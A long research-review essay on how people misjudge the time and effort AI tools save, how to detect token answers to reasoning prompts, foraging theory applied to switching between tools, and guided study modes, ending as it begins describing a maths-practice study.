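A Stanford-led team published two studies of such estimates in May 2026. Both used 24 tasks that take under five minutes, such as naming an Olympic medalist, finding a spelling mistake or summarising an article. Half were harder versions of the other half.

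In the first, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, 401 people forecast how long the tasks would take them alone and with help, and 836 did the tasks either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window. The forecasters expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, but the people who used it took about as long as those who worked alone. The forecasts were accurate on average for working alone but almost a minute too short for working with AI. People expected to save only 17 seconds with help from a highly intelligent fellow participant, so they weren't just optimistic about help in general.

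In one task, people had to construct an argument with the same logical form as an example. They expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but it made them nearly two minutes slower, largely because GPT-4o's long, formal answers were hard to follow. Across all the tasks, the model responded in less than three seconds and people spent the rest of the time writing prompts and reading answers, so a faster model would have saved them little time.

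Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, with 600 forecasters and 1,001 people who did the tasks. This time, the forecasters also predicted effort. Effort in the table is the average of five ratings, from mental demand to stress, on a seven-point scale.

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
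| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved by AI | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant. On the easier versions of the tasks, people were ten seconds slower with AI than without it.

People were much better at forecasting effort. They accurately predicted how little effort working with AI would take and somewhat overestimated the effort of working alone, but about 70 percent of the reduction they expected was real. Ratings of mental demand differed by nearly a full point between working alone and working with AI. So someone who uses AI on these tasks to avoid thinking is mostly right about how much effort it saves, even if it saves no time.

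Yu and colleagues nevertheless call using AI on such tasks inefficient because, they argue, it saves no meaningful time or effort. Their evidence on effort comes from two other experiments in which people chose whether to use AI, and those who used it reported slightly more effort. But people may have turned to AI because they were finding the task hard. The figures in the table are better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or with AI.

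Some people may also have used AI to avoid mistakes. The researchers removed wrong and careless answers before comparing times, including 4.7 percent of the unaided answers in the second study and 2.3 percent of the AI-assisted ones, so the comparison leaves out any gain in accuracy. In *Physical effort and task errors influence the choice for cognitive offloading* (Aust, Weis and Kunde, 2025), participants judged whether two patterns were identical or mirror images, either by rotating one in their heads or by turning a knob that rotated it on the screen. When 36 people had to use each method in turn, the knob was slightly slower but led to far fewer errors. Given a choice, they used it on about half the trials. The times alone might suggest that they had misjudged the knob, but they may have been giving up speed for accuracy.

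### Whether disliking thought distorts the forecast

In the first Stanford study, people who were more averse to thinking expected AI to save more time. The study measured this aversion with two statements from the Need for Cognition questionnaire, including "Thinking is not my idea of fun." The second study used the whole questionnaire, and people expected AI to save 5.4 seconds more for each point lower they scored on its five-point scale.

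If this is right, disliking effort may lead people to misjudge it, by making thinking seem slower than it is. But 5.4 seconds is small compared with the average expected saving of 55.7 seconds, and the analysis combined forecasts about AI with forecasts about help from another person. The researchers also treated a larger expected saving as a larger error, but people who dislike thinking may actually be slower on their own, in which case AI would save them more time.

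*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* also concludes that much of the effort of using AI lies in writing the prompt. People copied 18.5 percent of their prompts from the instructions, and rated the effort a modest 0.14 points lower when they did. In the second study, where people copied 41 percent of their prompts, the difference was smaller and not significant. If the conclusion holds, direct-answer options also take some thought, and judgment-preserving tools add less effort than they seem to.

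### Using AI more than people say they would

Yu and colleagues also let 498 people choose whether to use the chatbot on each of four tasks. They used it on 47 percent of the tasks, while the forecasters had chosen it for 33 percent. On the easier versions, they used it on 38 percent, while the forecasters had chosen it for 20 percent. Almost none of the forecasters said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54 percent of the people who got that task used it.

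The researchers conclude that people don't realise how much they use AI. However, they asked the forecasters how they would prefer to do each task, not what they would actually do. They also counted a single prompt as use, even if the person already had an answer and was only curious. People can also give in to the temptation to use AI without having misjudged the effort. The chatbot was directly below the answer box, and a participant in a later experiment explained, "I used AI because it was there."

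Scores on the Need for Cognition questionnaire didn't predict who used AI, but optimism about AI did. This counts only slightly against the effort explanation, because the questionnaire is a weak measure of effort aversion.

In the later experiment, 592 people either did two tasks with AI, did two tasks alone or filled in a personality questionnaire. All then did two easy tasks with AI available. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5 percent of these tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started alone. Those who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Working alone first didn't reduce AI use compared with filling in the questionnaire.

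Yu and colleagues take this to mean that experience with AI makes people's estimates worse. But participants had used only one method in the first phase, and the timer was hidden, so they had little chance to learn which was faster. They might have carried on with what they were already doing, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants also gave their opinions about speed after choosing, so they may have been justifying their choices.

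### Feedback about practice

People can also misjudge what they gain by thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feedback helps. In the study, 704 UK adults practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. One group practised without AI. The other four had an assistant that gave hints by default and the full answer only on request. One of these four had only the assistant, one also got written feedback after each problem, one could also earn points for relying on the assistant less, and one had both the feedback and the chance to earn points.

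A language model wrote the feedback from a record of each person's requests. The feedback described how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice, and gave them something to consider about their own understanding. If the assistant had worked through a problem, for example, the feedback could point out that the person had practised reading a solution instead of producing one. Maier and colleagues told the model not to praise or blame anyone, or suggest that they use the assistant less.

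In the two reward groups, a correct practice answer earned ten points if the person had asked for no help or only guidance, five if they had asked for a partial result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

| Group | Practice problems with a full-answer request | Test questions correct | Effort in practice (out of 9) | Effort in test (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
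| No AI | – | 65% | 7.63 | 7.57 |
| AI only | 18% | 62% | 7.55 | 7.77 |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% | 7.24 | 7.52 |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% | 7.84 | 8.09 |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% | 7.51 | 7.70 |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95 percent interval 0.22 to 1.00). It also raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). Both results were significant in the researchers' planned one-sided tests but would narrowly have missed significance in ordinary two-sided tests. The reward had no clear effect on either outcome. People who got feedback did about as well on the test as people who had practised without AI, so the feedback may have prevented a loss without clearly producing a gain.

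It isn't clear why the feedback worked. It didn't make people noticeably better at predicting their test scores, so we have no evidence that it corrected their view of their own ability. It mainly reduced repeated requests. After asking for one full answer, people asked for another on the next problem 56 percent of the time with feedback and 70 percent without. They may have realised what practice they were missing, but they may also have felt watched, because a bar after each problem showed how much of the work the assistant had done.

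The feedback group rated their effort about 0.6 points lower than the reward group, in both practice and the test. During practice, this may be because the feedback group kept asking for hints. The reward group used the assistant less overall and seems to have asked for fewer hints too, even though asking for hints didn't lose them points. But nobody had help in the test, so hints can't directly explain the difference there. The reward group might have learned less, been worse at fractions to begin with, or tried harder to earn points. Maier and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test any of these explanations.

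Need for Cognition did matter in this experiment, where people who scored one point higher had about half the odds of asking for a full answer. Fractions took much more effort than naming a medalist, so people who dislike thinking had more to avoid. But the feedback covered the benefits of thinking, not how long it takes or how hard it feels, so the experiment can't show whether people would think more if they knew how much effort it took.

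### Telling dislike from misjudgment

An experimenter could describe two versions of a tool, one that makes users answer before it does and one that answers immediately, and ask people to forecast the time, effort and accuracy of each. They would then use both versions on similar tasks, in random order, while the experimenter measured the same three things. Next, a random half would see their forecasts beside their results, and the other half would see something neutral. Everyone would then choose between the versions for new tasks, preferably some days later. Forecasting may itself change how people work, so another group should skip that step.

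If people stop using the tool because they misjudge the effort, those who overestimated it most should return most often after seeing their results. If they judge the effort correctly and dislike it, seeing their results shouldn't change their minds, but making the thinking easier or more rewarding should. If people return equally often after feedback whether or not their forecasts were right, they are probably doing what they think the experimenter wants.

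Both diagnoses can apply to the same person. Suppose someone would pay eight cents to avoid the effort they expect a check to take, but only six cents to avoid the effort it actually takes. They have overestimated the effort, but even after learning this, they will still skip the check if it gains them only five cents.

The experimenter also has to separate effort from time. Aust and colleagues tried to do this in a second experiment, in which 48 people had to turn the knob for three quarters of a second whether it was loose or stiff. They used the loose knob on 26.0 percent of trials and the stiff one on 21.9 percent. People still spent 0.19 seconds longer turning the stiff knob. Adjusting for this difference reduced the effect of stiffness but didn't eliminate it. With an AI tool, the experimenter could show some people only their times and others only their effort ratings.

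None of these studies asked people to predict how much effort a judgment-preserving tool would take. Users who expect such a tool to be slow and demanding are probably right, since Chen and Gero's prototypes were both, but they may overestimate the time and effort involved. Correcting their estimates would probably bring back only users who had almost kept using the tool.

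## Recognising token answers to required reasoning prompts

Someone who dislikes the effort a tool requires can keep using it by typing "looks fine" into the box for their reasons. Survey researchers have the same problem with people who agree to fill in a questionnaire and then barely think about their answers.

The best-known explanation comes from the psychologist Jon Krosnick. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), he argued that when a good answer would take a lot of mental effort, some people settle for one that is merely satisfactory. He called this satisficing, a term he borrowed from Herbert Simon.

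### How people answer without thinking

As Krosnick explained in *Survey Research* (1999), a careful respondent goes through four steps. They work out what the question means, search their memory for relevant information, combine what they find into a judgment, and choose the available answer that fits it best. In weak satisficing, people take less care over all four steps. In strong satisficing, they skip the search and the judgment and give an answer that should seem reasonable to the researcher. They often take a cue from the wording of the question, and may pick at random if they find none.

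Suppose an AI tool recommends a supplier and asks the user why the recommendation might be wrong. To answer properly, the user has to understand what would count as wrong, look for evidence in their memory or in the documents, weigh it and write an answer. A weak satisficer might open only the first document, while a strong satisficer would open none and write "the data may be out of date", which fits almost any recommendation. Only the strong satisficer's response is clearly perfunctory compliance, because even a quick look at one document could change the user's mind.

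Krosnick expected satisficing to become more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as people's ability and motivation rise. Ability includes practice at thinking about the topic and having a judgment ready. Motivation depends on things like Need for Cognition, tiredness, how much the topic matters to the person, and whether they think the survey will do any good. Survey researchers often write this as a ratio:

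Likelihood of satisficing ∝ task difficulty / (ability × motivation)

The ratio is a heuristic, not a law fitted to data. Its terms have no units, and it grows without limit as motivation approaches zero, whereas a likelihood can't exceed one. Taken literally, it also implies that halving motivation raises the likelihood as much as doubling difficulty does, which is far more precise than the evidence allows. Krosnick wrote only that the likelihood "may be a function of" the three factors.

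The evidence mostly supports the predicted directions. Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017), in *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, found that people gave round numbers more often when they were low in ability or motivation and when the questions were harder. People who consulted their records rounded less. But Krosnick also reports results that don't fit the predictions. In one study, the order of the answers didn't sway people most when they cared little about the topic. In another, longer questions didn't increase the effect of answer order.

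The ratio is still a useful reminder that a token answer can have several causes. Someone who writes "not sure" may be unwilling to think, or may have thought about the question without reaching an answer.

### Fast answers, repeated text and the first option

YouGov's *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?* lists three common signs of satisficing: rushing through the survey, failing attention checks and choosing the same response many times in a row ("straight-lining"). Rushing and straight-lining have obvious equivalents in an AI tool.

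A user who submits a reason before they could have read the AI's suggestion may be rushing, or may be an expert who doesn't need to read it in full. At 240 words a minute, a 120-word suggestion takes half a minute to read, so a reason that arrives after five seconds can't reflect a full reading. Krosnick's definition of ability covers people who have thought about the topic many times and already know what they think. These people should be both quick and careful, so a fixed time limit would flag some of the best users. It would be fairer to compare each person with their own usual speed on similar cases, and to check whether their fast answers are less accurate.

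Long response times can also mislead. In *ReflectEd* (Sakib, Tarin and colleagues, 2025), 20 students worked in pairs on a poster for a week and answered questions about their progress between two meetings. The half given more demanding questions, with an extra reflection on the sixth day, spent longer on each reflection (228 seconds against 180) but completed fewer of those assigned (80 percent against 97). The extra time may well reflect harder thinking, but if the least patient students skip reflections, the average time can rise without anyone thinking harder.

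Giving the same reason for case after case is the equivalent of straight-lining. It is suspicious when the cases differ in ways that matter, but an accountant who rejects ten receipts because none of them has a date should write the same thing ten times. People also tend to repeat their answers when the prompts are repetitive.

Some tools let users choose a reason from a list, and a hurried user may take the first acceptable one. Krosnick found good evidence of this in surveys. When people read unordered options, such as possible national problems, the order didn't always affect their choices, but whenever it did, it favoured the options near the top. The effect tended to be stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills. When the options were read aloud, nearly all the order effects favoured the last ones, probably because people remembered them best.

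We can't tell from one choice of the top reason whether a user read the others. If the tool lists four reasons in random order, the best one will be at the top a quarter of the time, and a careful user will pick it. The best reason will be at the top of five lists in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so a user who picks the top reason five times in a row is probably not reading the rest. This test works only if the order is random. If the tool puts its most plausible reason first, picking that one may be correct.

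Some tools ask users to tick a box confirming a statement such as "I have checked this answer". A tick is weak evidence that the user checked anything, because many people will agree with nearly any statement. Krosnick cites ten studies in which an average of 52 percent of people agreed with a statement, but only 42 percent disagreed with its opposite.

### Blank boxes and short answers

An empty box looks like the clearest sign that a user hasn't engaged with a prompt. Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025) found many in *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff*. They gave students in an online data science course a button that produced AI hints about errors in their Python code. In the first of two trials, students received an optional reflection prompt before each hint, after each hint or not at all. If the researchers had required an answer, some of the blanks would presumably have become token answers.

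Before a hint, a planning prompt asked what steps the problem required and where the student was stuck. An evaluation prompt asked whether another approach might work. Students wrote something for 13 of the 16 planning prompts (81.3 percent) and 11 of the 19 evaluation prompts (57.9 percent). They rated 43.8 percent of the hints that followed planning prompts as helpful, compared with 66.7 percent of those that followed evaluation prompts.

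Choi and colleagues see this as a trade-off between reflection and satisfaction, but the data come from only 12 students, and four more answers to the evaluation prompt would have almost closed the gap in response rates. The researchers ran no statistical tests on this comparison because the numbers were so small. Mismatched hints could also explain the lower ratings. The AI in this trial didn't see what students had written, and the researchers noticed that some hints missed the concerns students had just expressed. Someone who has named the step they are stuck on will easily notice when the hint is about a different one.

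In the second trial, the AI did see the reflections. Sixty-four students received 411 hints, each after a reflection prompt. One group had to say what the bug might be, and the other also had to say how it affected the program and how to fix it. The group with the longer prompt suggested more fixes but rated the hints lower (p = 0.017). So hints that ignored the students' concerns can't be the whole explanation. But the test treated every rating as independent, although the same students gave many of them, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. And a student who suggests a fix when asked for one has not necessarily thought more deeply.

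The timing of the prompt had a clearer effect. Students answered roughly two thirds of the prompts that came before a hint, but only 18 of the 48 that came after one. In 11 of those 18 answers, students mainly judged the hint instead of their own work, and some just wrote "helpful". Once students had the hint, they had little reason to analyse the problem for the researchers.

Length is a poor guide to the thought behind such answers. One student's four-word answer, "hint was not relevant", is a definite judgment that the student could have reached only by reading the hint. Other students pasted in an error message and nothing else. Choi and colleagues excluded these answers when assessing the quality of the reflections in the second trial, which is sensible because the students hadn't written any of the text. But someone helping with code often needs to see the error message.

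Even a good written answer may change nothing. In the first trial, students solved the problem on their next attempt after 23.1 percent of the hints that followed a prompt, compared with 22.0 percent of the hints in the group without prompts. Designers therefore need to check what users do next as well as what they write.

A response box can also be empty because the user never saw it. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) followed 25 graduate students who practised therapy by talking to simulated patients. After each session, the software randomly chose whether the review would include AI feedback and whether it would ask about the whole session or about particular things the student had said. Students completed 16 of 88 reflections on particular remarks, but only 1 of 48 on the whole session.

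This difference may overstate students' preference for specific questions, because a software fault affected 48 percent of the occasions on which the trial assigned a whole-session reflection, and students didn't always see the questions. Louie and colleagues excluded these occasions from their main estimates, but they don't say whether they also excluded them from the 48 occasions used to calculate the completion rate. If they didn't, students may have seen the questions only about 25 times. The one completed reflection would then give a rate of 4 percent instead of 2, which is still lower than the 18 percent for specific questions, but one completion is very little evidence. A designer who treated every blank as a refusal would have miscounted some that the software fault caused.

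### Copying the AI's words

Some students in this trial saw their own remark beside an alternative from the AI. They had to describe the important differences, say how the patient might have responded to the alternative, and write what they would say now. Of 17 final answers, ten combined the two versions, five copied the AI's version word for word, and two kept the original. Without an AI alternative, students kept their original remark in five of ten cases.

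The five copied answers might be perfunctory, but they might also be right, because the question was what the student would say now and the AI's version may have been better. Answers to the earlier questions would be more informative. A student who explained why the alternative would have helped the patient had thought about it, even if they then copied it. A combined answer doesn't prove that the student thought about it, since changing two words of the AI's sentence also produces one.

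Students rated their practice highest when they got AI feedback with questions about particular remarks (5.90 out of 7, compared with 4.61 for whole-session questions without feedback). These ratings don't show that they valued the reflection, because they were asked to rate the practice session, not the reflection, and they completed fewer than a fifth of the reflections on particular remarks. Many of them may just have liked reading the AI's alternative.

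Software can easily detect text copied from the tool itself, but text from another chatbot is much harder to detect. Users can paste the prompt into ChatGPT and ask for three sentences on why the supplier might be a bad choice. The result will be long, specific and different for every case, so it won't have the brevity or repetition that help identify other token answers. It might even get the highest marks. Choi and colleagues looked for reflections that described the error, explained its cause and proposed a fix, and a language model can supply all three in seconds.

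Neither Choi and colleagues nor Louie and colleagues report checking whether students had a chatbot write their reflections, so we can't tell how many did. Students in the programming course could easily have done so because it was entirely online. Using a second chatbot isn't unusual either, since some programming students did so while they had an AI teaching assistant. Sakib and colleagues told their participants not to use language models during the poster task, but the students worked remotely for a week, so the instruction depended largely on their honesty.

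Timing can help identify token answers. If eighty words appear within a second of the prompt, the user must have pasted them. But people also paste from their own notes, and someone writing in a second language may work out a reason and then ask a chatbot to phrase it. A short follow-up question about one detail of the reason would reveal more, if the user has to answer it without help. A case in which the AI's advice is wrong would also reveal more, because a user who has let a chatbot do the thinking may submit an eloquent reason for accepting the mistake, although the chatbot may also catch it for them.

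### Several signs in one log

Each of these signs has an innocent explanation, but the explanations often differ, so several signs together can be much stronger evidence than any one of them. In the invented log below, three insurance workers review short claims with an AI tool that requires a reason for each decision. The AI recommends paying all three claims, each time describing the damage as "consistent with the policy terms". It is wrong about the third claim because the policy had expired.

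| User | Claim | Seconds | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 7 | Burst pipe, covered | Pay |
| Ana | 2 | 6 | Storm, roof covered | Pay |
| Ana | 3 | 9 | Policy expired in May | Reject |
| Ben | 1 | 6 | Consistent with the policy terms | Pay |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | Consistent with the policy terms | Pay |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | Consistent with the policy terms | Pay |
| Carla | 1 | 52 | Consistent with the policy terms | Pay |
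| Carla | 2 | 45 | Consistent with the policy terms | Pay |
| Carla | 3 | 71 | Leak came after the policy ended | Reject |

A rule that flagged fast answers would catch Ben but also Ana, who is just experienced. Her reasons fit the claims, and she spots the expired policy. A rule that flagged copied or repeated reasons would catch Ben but also Carla, who evidently reads each claim, uses the AI's phrase when she agrees with it and writes her own reason when she doesn't. Only Ben shows all four signs: he answers fast, copies the AI, repeats himself and accepts the wrong advice.

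Suppose 20 percent of answers are perfunctory. Suppose also that 80 percent of perfunctory answers are fast and 60 percent are copied, while 30 percent of thoughtful answers are fast and 10 percent are copied. A fast answer then has a 40 percent chance of being perfunctory, and a copied answer has a 60 percent chance. If speed and copying are unrelated within each group, an answer that is both fast and copied has an 80 percent chance.

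Speed and copying may well be related. Experts might save time on routine cases by using a stock phrase, which would make their thoughtful answers both fast and copied. If all the thoughtful copied answers were also fast, the chance that a fast, copied answer is perfunctory would fall from 80 to about 55 percent. The third claim is valuable because it doesn't depend on how Ben types. But even a careful person sometimes misses an error, so a manager would need several such claims to fairly accuse him of not reading them.

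The signs also miss some people who give token answers. Oppenheimer (2009) points out that some careless survey participants are easy to spot, while others skim the instructions or answer haphazardly in ways that no search for unusual responses will find. Someone who waits 40 seconds and then types a plausible reason chosen at random would look much like Carla on the first two claims.

If Ben is not thinking, the log doesn't show whether he dislikes the effort or has another reason, such as a long run of correct advice.

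### What users can gain and survey respondents can't

Survey respondents rarely gain anything from a better answer, and giving a careless opinion about inflation usually does them no harm. Krosnick lists reasons why they might make an effort anyway, such as enjoying a challenge, expressing themselves or helping a government make better decisions. An insurance worker who approves an invalid claim, however, might be harmed by the mistake, and a student who thinks about a bug may be able to fix the next one alone. By Krosnick's account, these users should be more motivated to think than survey respondents, as long as they believe that thinking will help.

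According to YouGov, survey respondents who have run out of mental energy often finish anyway because they feel obliged to the researcher, but their answers get worse. Few people feel obliged to a chatbot, so when an AI tool becomes tiresome and another is available, its least willing users may leave before writing many token answers. A fall in token answers could therefore mean that people have started thinking, or that those who weren't thinking have left.

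A survey researcher also wants the written answer itself, whereas in an AI tool the answer is usually a means to a better decision, and people can think carefully without writing much down. Carla's first two reasons are worthless as text, but she had read the claims. Forcing her to write a fresh reason each time would make her spend more effort on wording and might not improve her decisions. The designer could instead ask her only for the fact that would change her mind.

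Researchers usually can't look up the right answer to an opinion question, so they have to infer carelessness from signs such as speed and repetition. The designer of an AI tool can often check whether the advice was right and, if it was wrong, whether the user noticed. Where this is possible, it is better evidence of thought than anything the user types in the text box.

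## Predicting when users take the first answer or go elsewhere

A user who doesn't want to give a reason for accepting an AI's answer can often open another chatbot. How soon they leave should depend on what they are getting from the tool and how quickly they could get something as good elsewhere. In *Information foraging*, Pirolli and Card (1999) adapted a theory of such decisions from biologists who study how animals look for food.

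A bird eating berries from a bush finds them more slowly as the bush empties, until it would do better to fly to another. Pirolli and Card applied the same reasoning to people looking for information that comes in clusters, such as websites. They also considered which items are worth pursuing, and how people judge this from cues such as the wording of a link. They called these cues "information scent", because people have to decide whether to read a page before they know what it contains.

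### When to leave a source

The leaving rule comes from the biologist Eric Charnov. As Eliassen (2009) explains, a forager should leave a patch when its current rate of gain there drops to the average rate in the habitat. For a reader, that average has to include the time spent moving between sources.

Suppose reading a source for t seconds is worth √t points, and the next source is T seconds away. The reader's average rate is √t / (t + T) points per second, and the current rate is 1 / (2√t). The reader does best to leave when the current rate falls to the average rate, which happens when t = T. The best reading time therefore equals the time it takes to reach the next source. If reaching the next source takes 5 seconds instead of 60, the best reading time also falls to 5 seconds.

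| Seconds spent reading each source | Points per minute if the next source is 60 seconds away | Points per minute if it is 5 seconds away |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 13.4 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| 60 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| 120 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

Someone who spends only five seconds reading each source gets much less from each one but reads so many more that they gain more overall. Judged by total gain, skimming can be the best use of their time.

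The rule depends on strong assumptions. Stephens (1988), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, lists several, including that the gain starts at zero, rises and eventually levels off, and that the forager meets patches one at a time and already knows how rich they are. *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* adds that the forager can't look for a new patch while using the current one, and doesn't change its leaving time based on what it finds there. People using AI can easily break these assumptions, for instance by reading one answer while a second chatbot writes another. My example also assumes that the value of different sources adds up, which it doesn't if the second source repeats the first. The best reading time equals the travel time only because I chose a square root for the gain curve.

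Eliassen asks how a forager could know the average rate in its habitat. Constantino and Daw, in *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task*, studied how people learn when to leave a source that is running out. AI users may learn the wrong average, because people tend to overestimate how much time a chatbot will save them.

The rule also leaves out mental effort, but we can add it to the example. Suppose the next source is 60 seconds away and each second of reading takes effort worth a thirtieth of a point. The best reading time then falls from 60 seconds to 36. Someone who doesn't mind effort would also read for 36 seconds if the next source were 36 seconds away, so reading time alone can't show how averse a person is to effort. If getting to the next source took as much effort per second as reading, the best reading time would return to 60 seconds. Effort aversion should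 therefore make people leave a tool sooner only if it takes more thought than the alternative.

### When one answer is enough

Many people want a single answer rather than a stream of information. A simpler rule applies to them, which is to search again only if the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the time and effort of another search.

Suppose someone has found a train ticket for $20, and another website is equally likely to offer any price from $10 to $30. The other website has a one in two chance of being cheaper, and would then save them $5 on average, so the expected saving from checking it is $2.50. If the first ticket costs $14, the chance is only one in five and the average saving $2, so the expected saving is 40 cents. Someone who would pay a dollar to avoid the time and effort of another search should look again in the first case and buy the ticket in the second.

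The same rule applies to an AI's answer, except that a wrong answer may look just like a right one, while the buyer can see that $20 is a high price.

### From engineers' sources to AI summaries

Researchers noticed long before the web that people prefer sources that are easy to reach. In 1968, Peter Gerstberger and Thomas Allen reported that engineers chose sources of technical information mainly for their accessibility, not their quality. In 2007, Bing Pan and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Google results shown to students, who still favoured the links at the top. The students may have been saving effort, but they may also have trusted Google to put the best results first.

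Students behaved similarly with tutoring software. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* cites a 2004 study by Vincent Aleven and colleagues that classed 72 percent of students' help-seeking as unproductive.

AI summaries have made the first answer even easier to reach. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data that 900 American adults shared for March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. The last row of the table is the remainder after the other rows are counted.

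| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to another site | about 65% | about 69% |

People opened the sources that a summary cited only 1 percent of the time, even though 88 percent of summaries cited at least three. Some may have checked the summary in other ways, since about two thirds searched again or went elsewhere. Others may have asked something simple, such as when a shop closes, and had no reason to read further. Pew Research Center didn't assess whether the summaries were right, so its figures can't show overreliance.

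They also don't show how much the summaries changed people's behaviour, because Google doesn't add them at random. A summary appeared for 53 percent of searches with at least ten words but only 8 percent of those with one or two. Someone who types the name of a bank probably wants its website, while someone who asks a question may be satisfied with a sentence. Pew Research Center also collected the search results in April, so some people may have seen a different page in March. According to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025), Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. Google has an interest in saying so, but the difference between searches with and without summaries does weaken the comparison.

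### A study mode that users can switch off

OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* describes how it asks questions, gives hints, and tells students who ask for the answer that they will learn more by working it out. Users can turn it off with a click at any point in a conversation and get a direct answer. The leaving rule predicts that many will do so as soon as the guidance becomes slow. But some should stay, because a student practising for an exam gains little from an answer they can't reproduce in the exam.

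Guided modes seem to be harder on students. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) compared three modes among high school students. The tutor mode led to more active processing of the material than the solver mode, but also to more visible signs of stress. The collaborator mode also led to more processing than the solver mode, with no significant increase in stress. If this holds up, designers may be able to get students to think more without adding strain. The study was exploratory, though, and observers inferred stress from students' behaviour.

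There appear to be no public figures on how many people use study mode, how long they stay in it or how often they switch it off. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* promised a deeper analysis after longer studies. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports that Americans send more than 460 million messages a week about schoolwork at the busiest times of the school year, but gives no figures for study mode. It also reports that people attempted an answer in 58 percent of the conversations in which they tested themselves. That tells us little about ordinary homework, because people who test themselves have already chosen to think. OpenAI says it can't yet tell how often students are practising productively and how often they just want a quick answer.

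Even a record of every switch out of study mode would miss students who get answers without leaving it. *TeachLM* (2025) reports from first-hand use that study mode still seemed to give away answers with little prompting, though OpenAI may have fixed this since.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced that teenagers or their parents can choose hours when study mode is on by default. ChatGPT can also direct teenagers to study mode when they appear to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. More teenagers will probably use study mode as a result, but that wouldn't show that they dislike mental effort any less, because people often leave default settings alone.

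Until OpenAI publishes usage data, the closest evidence comes from university courses. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, answer-seeking was 92.0 percent with an unrestricted chatbot and 66.5 percent with tools designed to guide students. The guidance may have reduced answer-seeking, but the tools were also used in different courses. The unrestricted chatbot was for all the coursework in an upper-level computing course, while the guided tools were mostly optional extras in other subjects.

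Two of the guided tools served the same biochemistry course. Conversations averaged 9.0 messages with the tool that gave answers when students pressed for them, and 14.5 with the one that asked guiding questions until students showed that they understood. Students may have needed more messages to reach the answer with the second tool, so the longer conversations don't necessarily show greater engagement.

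Students also stay away from AI tools when there is no answer to get from them. *Study: Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn't Mean They'll Use Them* describes two trials of an AI reading tutor with about 350 elementary school pupils. Among those assigned to use it on their own, just over 60 percent in one district and 53 percent in the other ever logged on. The alternative to the tutor was anything else these pupils could do with the time, not a quicker answer.

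### Few follow-up questions

In *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026) gave an AI maths tutor to 12 students in China for 12 days. The students were in grades 7 to 9 and preparing for the Zhongkao, the high school entrance exam. They photographed a homework problem and received a step-by-step solution in which the final answer was easy to find. They could then ask about a confusing step or try a similar problem.

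Students opened the follow-up feature on 14 of 140 result screens and sent 12 questions. They were offered a similar problem 93 times and started one four times. Effort aversion would explain these numbers. One student said she gave up on very hard problems and wasn't used to typing her question out again, but she also said she could barely finish her homework, let alone do extra problems. Other students may not have noticed the follow-up feature or may have understood the solution without it.

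Feng and colleagues found that some students who went straight to the answer were using it to check their own work. One student had set up a function problem correctly but made an arithmetic mistake, and seeing the answer helped her find it. She told the researchers that she read the steps only if the answer matched. A log of only what she opened first would make her look as if she were avoiding the work.

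Students also abandoned solutions for reasons unrelated to effort. One stopped reading when she saw a method from high school, since even a correct method can lose marks in the exam if it's outside the syllabus. This is an example of information scent, because she judged from a single unfamiliar term that the rest wasn't worth reading.

The tutor was also slow, taking an average of 32 seconds per solution, and an outage stopped solutions altogether on two days of the study. Only 84 of 149 attempts to get a solution succeeded, and some students switched to another activity while they waited. With so few students, most of the follow-up questions could have come from two or three people. The study didn't measure learning, so it can't show whether students who skipped the follow-up questions missed much.

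### Faster maths practice after ChatGPT

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, looked for signs that students were getting answers from AI. It used data from ALEKS, an online platform where students practise maths and take college placement tests. The study compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require them to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. If something other than AI had changed how long students spend on maths, it should have affected both kinds of problem.

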